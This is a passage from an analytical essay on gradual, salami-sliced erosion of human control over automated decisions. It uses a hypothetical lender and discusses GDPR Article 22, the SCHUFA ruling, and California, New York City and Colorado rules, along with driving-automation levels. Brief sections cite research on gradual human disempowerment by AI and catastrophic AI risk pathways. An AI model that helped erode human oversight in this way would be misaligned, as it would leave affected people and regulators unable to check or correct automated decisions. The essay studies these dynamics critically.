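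Philosophers disagree about what his mistake is. Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this cannot explain what a man who never made a plan does wrong, since he breaks no resolution but still ends up in agony.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the mistake lies in the series of steps as a whole. Living a fairly pain-free life is what they call a vague project, because no definite moment completes it. The man can fail at it without taking any step that is irrational in itself. Keeping people in charge of loan refusals is a similar project, since its success doesn't depend on any particular file being read carefully.

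White finds this answer incomplete because it doesn't tell the man when he may turn the money down. He imagines someone who keeps writing an article in his office while a nearby nuclear plant leaks radiation. Writing regularly is also part of a vague project, but that doesn't make it reasonable to stay when the writer could work just as well at home. Elson objects in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that they have not shown the puzzle to be more than another sorites, and that a mere sorites would give no reason to revise the standard theory of rational choice. A regulator doesn't need to settle this dispute, since hardly anyone thinks the man should go all the way to 1000.

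White's own solution is more useful to her. The man may advance the dial only if that step could have belonged to a plan that was reasonable at the outset, whether or not he made one. His mistake is to judge each setting only against "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor". Where neighbouring settings are too close to compare, White adopts the philosopher Erik Carlson's proposal to compare settings further apart. A board that cannot choose between review times of 23 and 16 seconds could compare the times at the start (15 minutes), after four changes (3 minutes) and after eight (35 seconds).

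White's rule applies only to people who could have planned for their present circumstances, and only if nothing relevant has changed in a way they could not have foreseen. A lender might claim to be exempt because nobody in the first year could plan for software that did not yet exist. Even if that is true, the lender could have decided how little reading it would accept without knowing which product would reduce it.

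The self-torturer also differs from the lender in that he feels the pain himself, whereas the lender keeps the savings and the applicants bear the wrongful refusals. The lender may reach the last setting with no regrets. The puzzle better describes a regulator, or a board that sincerely wants people to make the decisions, if it approves every step and then dislikes the result.

### Why watchers do not react

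Schelling put part of the blame on how burdensome it is to enforce a commitment over trifles, which means that trespasses below some level go unanswered. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. An intruder can exploit this by, for example, stopping a convoy and calling it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, he has a precedent and can go further.

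*Credible Commitments* describes an imagined Soviet seizure of West Berlin step by step. A Red Army division arrives to keep things calm after border clashes. Then the road to the city closes, and then East Germany offers to supply the city. The question "Is this an invasion?" follows each step, and each time there is an innocent explanation. The lender has innocent explanations too, such as a backlog it had to clear, and they are harder to challenge because they are often true.

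In an invented example, responding to a change puts a burden of 10 units on a regulator, counting staff time, legal fees and lost goodwill. Each of twelve slices does 3 units of harm. If she weighs each slice alone, she compares 3 with 10 and lets it pass. After all twelve, she has accepted 36 units of harm to avoid a burden of 10.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how many slices a response stops. If it stops only the current one, she is right never to respond, because she would lose 120 units stopping all twelve and prevent only 36 units of harm. If one response ends the whole series, she should respond to the first slice, losing 10 units to prevent 36. Responding is still worthwhile at the ninth slice, when four slices and 12 units of harm remain, but not at the tenth, when only 9 units remain.

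At the first slice, though, she doesn't know that eleven more will follow. Suppose the lender will either stop after one slice or go on to twelve, and let p be her estimate of the chance that it goes on. Responding is worthwhile if 3 + 33p is greater than 10, which requires p to be above about 21 per cent. A deliberate slicer will try to keep her estimate below that, while a lender that is drifting can honestly tell her that no series exists.

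Dividing responsibility makes a response even less likely. If each of four authorities counts only a quarter of the harm as its concern, each stands to lose 9 units over the entire series but would lose 10 by responding. None of them acts, even if all of them foresee every slice. Splitting a system between suppliers can have this effect when different authorities supervise the suppliers.

Schelling thought salami tactics can fail. In Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union kept adding to the load for a long time, apparently without realising that US tolerance had a limit. He suggested that a country unable to set a clear trip-wire might benefit from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it need not, which he compared to placing an occasional booby trap at random. A regulator could do the same by inspecting one change in ten, chosen at random. A lender that makes one change has a 10 per cent chance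 of an inspection, but one that makes twelve has a 72 per cent chance of at least one. This helps only if the inspector examines the whole arrangement, not just the latest change. Lower-cost responses would also help. If a formal query cost the regulator 2 units instead of 10, and were enough to block a slice, she could afford to send one every time.

### Erosion compared with open replacement

The lender's 2,500 officer-hours amount to about sixteen full-time jobs. A second, hypothetical lender has sixteen officers who use good software but still decide every case themselves. One day it announces that it has dismissed them and that an autonomous AI system will now decide all applications.

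Everyone can see what the second lender did and when, but no single day marks the change at the first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* warns that, with military systems, people may not detect small decreases in human control until they have already ceded authority. It suggests methods similar to longitudinal studies, which follow the same subject over a long period. A regulator could detect the first lender's erosion this way only if someone had recorded review times from the beginning.

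The second lender's board also made one decision, and the minutes name its members. At the first lender, ten changes may have come from ten managers, some of whom have left. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds the same difficulty on a much larger scale. It classifies society's gradual loss of control to AI as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how society integrates AI and making sure people's needs are met.

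A regulator can easily punish the second lender, which broke the rule as written. If it fines the first lender for its tenth change, it is punishing a cut of only eight seconds in review time. Other lenders also find an open breach easier to act on. If they have all agreed to use AI only to assist their staff, an open breach gives them an obvious occasion to act together against the firm responsible. If every firm instead cuts its review times by a third each year, none has visibly broken the agreement, and any firm that complains has done the same thing.

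The comparison is closer on reversal. The second lender could rehire its officers within weeks, while they still know how to judge a file. The first would have to rebuild skills that its remaining staff have lost or never acquired. But erosion gives people many chances to stop, and a recent small change is easier to undo than a mass dismissal. Open replacement can also spread quickly if rivals copy it before a regulator acts. Erosion is therefore probably easier to reverse than open replacement at the start, but harder by the end.

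*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument about erosion to the whole of society, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy and other systems without any single transformative advance in AI. Part of the reason is that human participation keeps these systems roughly in line with human interests in ways that formal controls don't record. A loan officer has this kind of influence when she calls an applicant's employer or complains to her manager about a foolish policy. The paper describes what could happen but does not measure how far it has gone.

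Gradual erosion can also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization* describes small disruptions that weaken a system's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. For the lender, that event might be a recession that brings in applicants unlike any the software has processed. Ten small changes would then fail together, and people might blame the recession.

### What makes the next step more likely

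The sorites explains why each step is allowed but not why anyone takes the next one. Explaining that requires a mechanism that links the steps. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that accepting one argument can make the next more likely to succeed without guaranteeing that it will.

Volokh (2003) identifies several such mechanisms in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He uses "slippery slope" for any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will make a decision you oppose. He writes about legislatures and courts, so applying his mechanisms to a company is an analogy, though often a close one.

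One mechanism is that an early step can lower the cost of a later one. Volokh imagines a town considering street cameras. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and three fifths want the full system. But 30 per cent of each of the last two groups think any cameras cost too much. The full system would therefore get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, while plain cameras get 56 per cent and pass. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection to cost disappears and the full system gets 60 per cent. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the outcome they liked least. At the lender, the expensive part may be the software that turns paper files into data, after which scoring the data would cost little extra.

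Precedents can also change attitudes. People with little time often take a practice's legality as evidence that it is right. They may also forget the original reason for allowing it and remember a broader one. A regulator might accept software summaries because officers can still open the full file. Five years later, people may cite her decision as if she had accepted that software reads the files.

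People also have sensible reasons to ignore small changes. Studying each one seems to take more time than it is worth, and anyone who objects risks looking petty or extreme. Few people would listen to an officer who complained about losing eight seconds. Volokh adds that journalists prefer novelty, so they are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence.

A decision can also shrink the group that would have opposed the next one. In another of Volokh's examples, half the voters own guns, and 80 per cent of owners and 25 per cent of everyone else oppose a handgun ban, or 52.5 per cent of all voters. If a costly training requirement gradually reduces owners to 40 per cent of voters, opposition falls to 47 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. At the lender, loan officers are the most likely to object, and after ten changes the reviewing left for them amounts to about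 a quarter of one full-time job.

A compromise may also be too much trouble to maintain, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* explains. If officers must read full files for some kinds of income and summaries for others, someone has to sort the files, train the staff and correct the mistakes. Sooner or later a manager will propose one procedure for everything, and reading summaries is cheaper than reading full files.

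The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had seen unexpected damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but those flights returned safely, and the people in charge came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. An organisation that does this takes the absence of disaster as proof that its old standard was too strict. At the lender, wrongful refusals stay hidden, so each cut in review time seems harmless and becomes an argument for the next.

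### When slopes stop

Many first steps don't lead to further ones. Volokh considers six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. He also thinks slippery slopes are unlikely when voters are well informed, have settled views and prefer a compromise to the opposite extreme. If 30 per cent want no cameras, 40 per cent want plain cameras and 30 per cent want cameras with face recognition, the middle group can vote with one side to install the cameras and then with the other to keep out face recognition. A lender's board could similarly approve summaries and reject scoring, as long as the members who want only summaries still hold the deciding votes when scoring comes up.

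How often slippery slopes stop is unknown. Volokh called for case studies of slopes that looked likely but never happened, and he admitted that such research is hard to do. A list of famous slopes that did happen is therefore weak evidence of the odds in a new case.

People can make a later step they fear less likely by putting a barrier in front of it. In Volokh's example, a town could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face recognition, or a constitutional right could rule out the full system. This can also help reformers, because voters who no longer fear the second step have less reason to block the first. A union might accept software summaries if its agreement with the lender ruled out automated scoring. Without that assurance, it might reject a useful tool and lose the benefits gradual delegation can bring.

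A slope may also end because the technology stops improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. If the lender's software stopped improving while officers were still catching serious errors, further cuts in review would be harder to justify. But the lender doesn't control how fast the technology improves.

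The lender might stop because each cut saves less than the one before. If every change cost the equivalent of 100 officer-hours a month to build and run, the sixth would still be worth making, because it would save 110 hours, but the seventh would save only 73. The lender would then stop at 1 minute and 19 seconds a file. If changes cost almost nothing, as a setting in a software update might, it would carry on to 16 seconds. It would still have little reason to remove the signature, because that would save at most another 43 hours a month and would openly break the rule.

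## Laws on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If an officer's signature counts as part of the decision, the lender avoids the article through the 43 hours a month it still spends on signatures.

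Later laws use other wordings, and each has a different weak point when a firm hands over control in pieces.

### The gap in Article 22

Article 22 lets a firm decide by software alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Adding a human signature therefore mostly spares the lender from having to explain its decisions.

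Europe's data protection authorities warned in joint guidelines of 2018 that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but Amsterdam's Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff reviewed each case. The court was not persuaded that this review was more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what its reviewers were qualified to judge.

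A court can therefore check whether the person who signed a decision actually reviewed it. But it can only do this one firm at a time, and only when somebody brings a case. Refused applicants rarely have reason to suspect that nobody read their files.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union asked which step was the decision, and had little need to examine what the person at the last step did.

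SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether someone will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96 per cent according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions about contracts. Hesse's state data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the EU court.

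SCHUFA's defence splits a loan refusal into two steps. One company calculates a score but decides nothing, and another company makes the decision and may well involve a person in it. On this view neither step is a solely automated decision, although together they led to OQ being refused a loan.

The Court disagreed. Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says a decision may include a "measure", and the Court read the word broadly enough to cover calculating a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Because the score played a "determining role" in the bank's answer, producing it was already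 a decision.

The Court also reasoned from the purpose of Article 22. If a score were only a preparatory act, firms could circumvent the article by dividing the work between them, which would leave a gap in the applicant's legal protection. SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

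The ruling removes the easiest defence for a lender that buys its scores, which is that a person at the bank signed off on the decision. The Court held that the decision is made when the score is produced, with no person involved, so a later signature doesn't make that stage any less automated. The test is how closely the bank clerks' answers follow the score, regardless of how carefully the clerks work.

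### When a bank does not draw "strongly" on the score

The Court's answer depends on the Wiesbaden court's assumption that the buyer "draws strongly" on the score. Verfassungsblog's commentary points out that, oddly, the same score may be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion but not when another weighs it alongside other information. Yet the agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it can't know which kind of bank will use the score. Treating every credit score as a decision could solve this problem. The commentary mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model, since it requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers however the scores are later used.

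The agency and the bank could also try to avoid meeting the condition through written terms. SCHUFA could require its customers by contract not to draw strongly on the score, and a bank could adopt a policy that the score is one factor among several. Such terms should not settle the matter, since the Court relied on what banks did with low scores. But showing that a bank doesn't follow them requires the refusal figures, which the applicant doesn't have.

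The Court did not say what percentage counts as "almost all". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores could have its clerks approve eight more, which would cut the refusal rate to 90 per cent, and it would be unclear whether the score still played a determining role.

The law is harder still to apply when a lender uses several scores. Suppose a bank buys scores from three agencies and refuses anyone who falls below the cut-off on at least two. If an applicant's first score is low and she has an independent 50 per cent chance of a low score from each of the other agencies, she has a 75 per cent chance of refusal. No single agency's score then leads to refusal in almost all cases, although the three scores together determine every outcome. A court could treat the bank's combination of the scores as the automated decision, but if a clerk signs the result, the dispute is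 again about whether she took any real part.

The judgment is also harder to apply to a single firm. When a lender builds its own score, the point about a determining role still applies. But there are no longer three parties, and the lender has the information an applicant would ask for, so the gap that concerned the Court does not arise in the same way. The judgment is even harder to apply to software that only summarises files. Anyone with the data can count how many refusals follow a low score, but there is no similar way to measure the effect of a letter left out of a summary.

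In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would keep the word "solely" but let a firm rely on contractual necessity even where a person could have made the decision. A lender that qualified would have less reason to have an employee sign off on refusals as a formality, because it could automate them openly and offer the safeguards. The proposal would therefore reduce disguised automation mainly by permitting more open automation.

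### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain and California

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act's provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026.

This replaces a bright line with a standard, which is harder to evade. A lender whose officers spend 16 seconds on a file would probably fail it, and one whose officers spend ten minutes would probably pass. Between those cases the sorites problem returns, because the statute does not identify the point at which human involvement stops being meaningful. British lenders also have less reason to evade the standard, because Parliament now generally allows solely automated decisions that don't use sensitive data,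 such as health records, as long as the firm informs people, hears their objections and offers human intervention.

California's rules on automated decision-making cover technology used to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) expects them to start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's. Under the regulations, a firm substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

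Those requirements cover information, competence and authority, but not time, the fourth condition for effective control. A lender could train its officers, give them the complete file and a working override button, and then allow them 16 seconds per file. An inspector could object that nobody can analyse a loan file in 16 seconds, but her case would depend on the single word "analyse". The test is also all or nothing, so an officer who satisfies it takes the tool outside the rules entirely, even if she follows 99 of every 100 recommendations.

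### Weighing the output in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions to have the tools audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's implementing rules narrowed that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other sources, including human judgement.

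An employer can get around the comparison of weights by splitting the software's share between two scores. If a software score has 60 per cent of the weight and an interview has 40 per cent, the law applies. If the employer instead uses two software scores weighted at 30 per cent each, the interview becomes the heaviest single criterion, and the decision may fall outside the law even though software still accounts for 60 per cent of it. The city could respond by adding the scores together, though the wording compares one output with each of the other criteria.

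Compliance appears to have been very low. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. These counts don't measure how many employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing ignored the law or considered its tool out of scope. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

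Employers in New York could decide privately that the law did not apply to them, and they did not have to show anyone their reasons. Colorado tries to change this.

### What Colorado counts as influence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaced a 2024 AI act that never came into force. The Act covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. It applies to a firm if an automated tool "materially influences" such a decision, even if a person makes the final choice, but it does not ban automation.

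An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a *de minimis* (negligible) factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. As a result, the Act gives employers no general exception for human review, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The firm adds that if an output made no real difference, employers would usually have no reason to use the tool.

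This Act would cover the lender from the first release that scored applicants, when its officers still spent ten minutes reading each file. Later cuts to reading time could not help the lender avoid the Act.

But none of the later cuts would add a duty either. Whether a file gets ten minutes of review or 16 seconds, the lender must notify applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. It must also let applicants correct wrong data, and it must keep records for three years. The amount of human judgement matters only when a refused applicant asks for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must then have authority to override the decision, be trained for the job, consider the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the tool's output, and not default to it. If the lender refuses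 4,000 people a month and 2 per cent of them ask for a review, 80 reviews of 15 minutes each take 20 hours. The other 3,920 refusals can stay at 16 seconds each.

The lender may not have to provide all 80, because the Act requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to The National Law Review (2026), the rules adopted in November put the burden of proof on a company that declines a review and require specific evidence. The factors include possible harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A lender partly controls the last factor. After ten rounds of cuts, it may have too few people who can judge a loan file, and it could cite the shortage it created as a reason to decline reviews.

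The Act preserves some record of small changes. Suppliers must notify their customers of material updates, including changes to default settings, and keep changelogs for three years, so an inspector could compare the newest release with the oldest. However, suppliers judge each update separately and need not report cosmetic changes that do not materially affect the tool's output. A release that moves the proposed outcome to the top of the screen might count as cosmetic. Changelogs also would not show how long an officer spends on a file, because they describe software.

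### Two ways to define a trivial factor

The statute does not specify how small an influence must be to fall outside the law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two alternative standards for comment.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A *de minimis* factor is | one with only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact | one that is not a substantial factor |
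| If other factors mattered more | that alone does not make the output *de minimis* | the output may be *de minimis* |
| Questions about the decision-maker | Did she see the output first? Did she see the primary evidence? Was her judgement independent? | Did she analyse other information? Did it matter much more? Did she have the knowledge and authority to decide? |
| Evidence for the firm | She recorded her judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off consistently | She independently reviewed substantial other information that fitted the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to do so |

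According to Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, firms with today's tools and workflows would find it easier to escape the Act under Standard 2. Standard 2 is also easier to defeat by splitting the software's contribution into small parts. A lender might decide on a 100-point scale, with ten separate software outputs contributing 6 points each and an officer's reading of the file contributing 40. Each output is small beside the other 94 points, so the lender could call each one insubstantial, even though together they make up 60 per cent of the decision. Standard 1 blocks that argument, because a factor does not become trivial just because others mattered more. The lender would have to split the outputs until each made only a trivial difference to escape Standard 1.

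Standard 1 also concerns the order of events, which an auditor can verify. If the software hides its score until the officer has entered her own answer, the auditor can tell from the log that she decided first, but not whether she decided well. She may enter "refuse" after a glance at the income figure. This design would at least stop officers from copying the score.

Under both standards, an output would be presumed to be a material influence if it scored, ranked or otherwise assessed the person, if the decision-maker reviewed it or the firm used it to screen what the decision-maker saw, and if it matched the final decision. The firm could rebut this presumption with evidence.

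The matching condition caused trouble because a careful reviewer will reject a bad application whether or not an automated system has also rejected it. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that stakeholders at the October hearing disagreed about cases where an automated output and an independent human review reach the same result. Some wanted the rules to depend on whether the person relied on the output, and others supported the presumption.

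Officers' agreement with the software doesn't by itself show that they rely on its score, but a lender can test whether they do by hiding the score from a random half of them. Suppose the officers who can't see the score refuse 60 of every 100 applicants the software would refuse, and those who can see it refuse 97. The score then changes the outcome for about 37 of those 100 applicants. If the figures are 95 and 97, the officers mostly reach the same decisions without it. Few firms will run this test unless they carry the burden of proof, since a bad result would be evidence against them.

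### The presumption Colorado adopted

The Department published a revised draft on 6 October. The National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the draft's standard as closer to California's, with an added presumption that the firm can rebut. The Department adopted its rules on 19 November.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes Colorado's adopted Rule 6.2. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the firm reviews it before or during its decision-making. Staney says the presumption is rebutted by evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time she had, and whether she had the authority to disagree. He writes a newsletter for recruiters and is not a legal authority, but if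 his summary is right, Colorado has included the condition that California left out.

The lender is weakest on the condition of time. It has been presenting the fall in officer-hours as a productivity gain, but if it now claims that its officers judge independently, the same figures are evidence against it.

The lender could also choose not to contest the presumption. Rebutting it would mean paying people to read applications properly, while complying with the Act takes only a notice on the lender's website and a paragraph in each refusal letter, so many firms may prefer to comply. Refused applicants would then learn that software influenced the result, and those who asked might get a proper review, but ordinary refusals would be as automated as before.

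Hiring shows why the presumption extends beyond the person who makes the final choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer that receives several hundred applications, has software rank them, and interviews mainly the people at the top. Say 20 of 300 applicants get interviews. The manager may judge those 20 carefully and can truthfully say that a person made the hiring decision, but the ranking ruled out the other 280 before anyone opened their applications. The law firm reads the adopted rules as covering outputs that filter or narrow what a decision-maker considers, as well as outputs that she reviews herself.

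The National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that the August draft included a model disclosure in which an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with its interviewers' scores. In New York City, an equally weighted score does not meet the test of counting more than any other criterion, so the same employer could fall outside Local Law 144 and tell the candidate nothing.

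Business groups objected to this breadth. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, told the Department in July that "non-de minimis" set a much lower threshold than California's and could discourage innovation. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption in line with the statute. The objection has some merit, because the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, while the presumption can arise merely because someone at the firm looked at the output. But the legislature expressly authorised the Department to use presumptions. The firm also knows how its officers work and the applicant does not, so it is sensible to place the burden on the firm, even if the presumption covers some harmless uses.

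Colorado also divides responsibility between suppliers and lenders differently from the SCHUFA judgment. The EU court attributed the decision to the agency that made the score. Under Colorado's October draft, the firm that makes the consequential decision keeps its duties even when a third party runs the tool, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains. To close the information gap that left OQ without an explanation, the Act requires suppliers to document the tool's uses, limits and training data for their customers. But a supplier may withhold trade secrets if it discloses that it has done so, and a company whose component ends up in a covered tool without its actual knowledge is not responsible as a developer. With a long enough chain of components, a lender could have to explain its decisions even though nobody has to tell it how the software works.

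### Tools that only summarise or route

The next small increase in autonomy may fall under an exemption. Colorado's Act excludes any tool that a person uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. The lender's handover began with such a tool, which replaced the file with a half-page summary.

The exemption may be narrower than firms assume. The statute refers to information "for human review of administrative processing", but Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's summary of the exemption has "or" in place of "of". That change would extend the exemption to summaries for human review of any kind. The statute's own wording seems to cover only tools that help a person check administrative work, such as whether a form is complete, so a summary written for a loan decision might not qualify. The Department repeated the statute's wording in August without explaining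 it.

A second exemption, which depends less on that word, covers using a tool to summarise or present information for human review, if "the system" produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The August draft defined an "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. So a summary is presumably exempt if it says the applicant had no earnings between March and August, but not if it calls the applicant's employment "unstable".

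The definition covers what the software writes but not what it leaves out. Every sentence in a summary can be accurate and free of opinion even if the summary omits the letter about an applicant's parental leave. Choosing which facts matter is arguably an inference about the applicant, but the wording does not make this clear.

A lender could combine this exemption with the evidence that rebuts the presumption. It could buy its summary tool and its scoring tool from different suppliers, then have an officer read the summary and record her judgement before opening the score. Under Standard 1 from August, her earlier judgement would count as evidence that the score had no material influence, and the summary tool would be exempt. The lender could argue that neither tool came under the Act, even though software had selected everything she knew about the applicant. The adopted rule offers some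 defence because what else she looked at matters, and a half-page summary is not much. But an inspector would have to insist that "what else" means payslips and letters.

Routing raises a similar problem. Suppose software sends 3,000 of the 10,000 applications to a fast queue, where officers spend 16 seconds on each and refuse 95 per cent. In the ordinary queue, officers spend three minutes on each and refuse 20 per cent. The statute exempts administrative routing only if it does not materially influence eligibility, and the choice of queue predicts the result nearly as well as a low SCHUFA score did. The lender can reply that the software merely found the weak applications. To check, an inspector could move a random sample from the fast queue to the ordinary one. If officers there also refuse 95 per cent of the sample, the routing changed little. If they refuse 70 per cent, the routing led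 to 25 of every 100 people in the fast queue being refused a loan they would otherwise have got.

### Whether Colorado's rules are in force

By late November the rules were adopted but not yet final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the Attorney General next gives a formal opinion on the rules, the Department files the rules and the opinion with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final 20 days after publication.

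A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. The AI company xAI is challenging the Act in federal court and has until about 17 December 2026, 28 days after the adoption of the rules, to file a motion asking the court to block it, though Moore & Van Allen note that xAI may not file one. A court order in the case bars the Attorney General from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, so the Act could take effect on 1 January 2027 before the state can enforce it.

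The Attorney General intends to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" once enforcement begins, while firms come into compliance, according to a cover letter that Crenshaw quotes. Crenshaw complains that this promise is vague and does not bind the office. The promise also favours firms that drift out of compliance gradually. A lender that reached 16 seconds through ten sensible-looking changes intended no violation, so it would be among the last firms the state pursued under these priorities.

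## Limits on full autonomy in vehicles, weapons and AI research

Colorado's presumption can apply to a tool that contributes only part of a decision. Rules on cars and weapons, and AI companies' own thresholds for automated research, more often depend on whether a system is fully autonomous. That leaves far more room for salami-slicing, because an arrangement stays within the limit as long as a person still supervises it in some way.

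### Driver assistance and the Level 3 line

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (standard J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a person could drive). At Level 2, software steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches for hazards and "supervises the driving automation system". From Level 3 upwards, the software does all the driving under set conditions. A Level 3 system might work only in slow motorway traffic, and a person must take over when alerted but need not watch the road until then.

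A carmaker can therefore automate all the steering, braking and accelerating without leaving Level 2. The level is wide enough to include both Tesla's Autopilot and its Full Self-Driving, because the driver must supervise each. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed on highways, while Full Self-Driving also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals on city streets, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Some in the industry call the more capable systems "Level 2-Plus", but one of the people behind the standard rejected the term, saying "There are no in-betweens!" in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021).

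Suppose a carmaker's first release requires a correction from the driver every 10 miles, a second every 100 miles and a third every 10,000 miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the time between corrections grows from 20 minutes to 333 hours, which is most of a year for someone who drives an hour a day. All three releases are Level 2, so the driver must still watch the road, but few people can stay attentive for that long, and the employee in the Uber test car had looked away after 19 minutes.

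The car may still have become much safer. If the driver catches 90 per cent of the early errors, she misses one every 100 miles. If she catches only 20 per cent of the late ones, she misses one every 12,500 miles. This would achieve the aim of a rule meant to reduce crashes, but not of one meant to keep a person in charge of the car.

### Why the maker's intention fixes the level

The international version of the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, defines the levels by each participant's role, which depends on the system's design and "not necessarily" on what anyone actually does, so a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

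The standard treats the level as an expression of what the maker intended, for two reasons. If behaviour set the level, a driver who fell asleep would move her Level 2 car to a higher level, and could perhaps blame the maker for a crash. Engineers also can't find the level by testing the car alone, since two cars can drive identically while one maker tells customers to watch the road and the other says they don't have to.

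Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* describes 2016 federal guidance that made manufacturers responsible for determining the automation level of their own systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would review each designation and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed.

Under California's own legal definition, a vehicle is autonomous if its technology can drive it without active physical control or monitoring by a person, and companies need a state permit to test or deploy one on public roads. Driver-assistance features don't count if they cannot do this "collectively or singularly". The word "collectively" prevents a maker from avoiding the definition by selling an autonomous car as a bundle of separate features. But a maker can still avoid it by leaving the monitoring to the driver, even if the driver does nothing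 else. In letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in late 2020, Tesla described Autopilot and the city-street version of Full Self-Driving as Level 2 systems.

### California's case against Tesla

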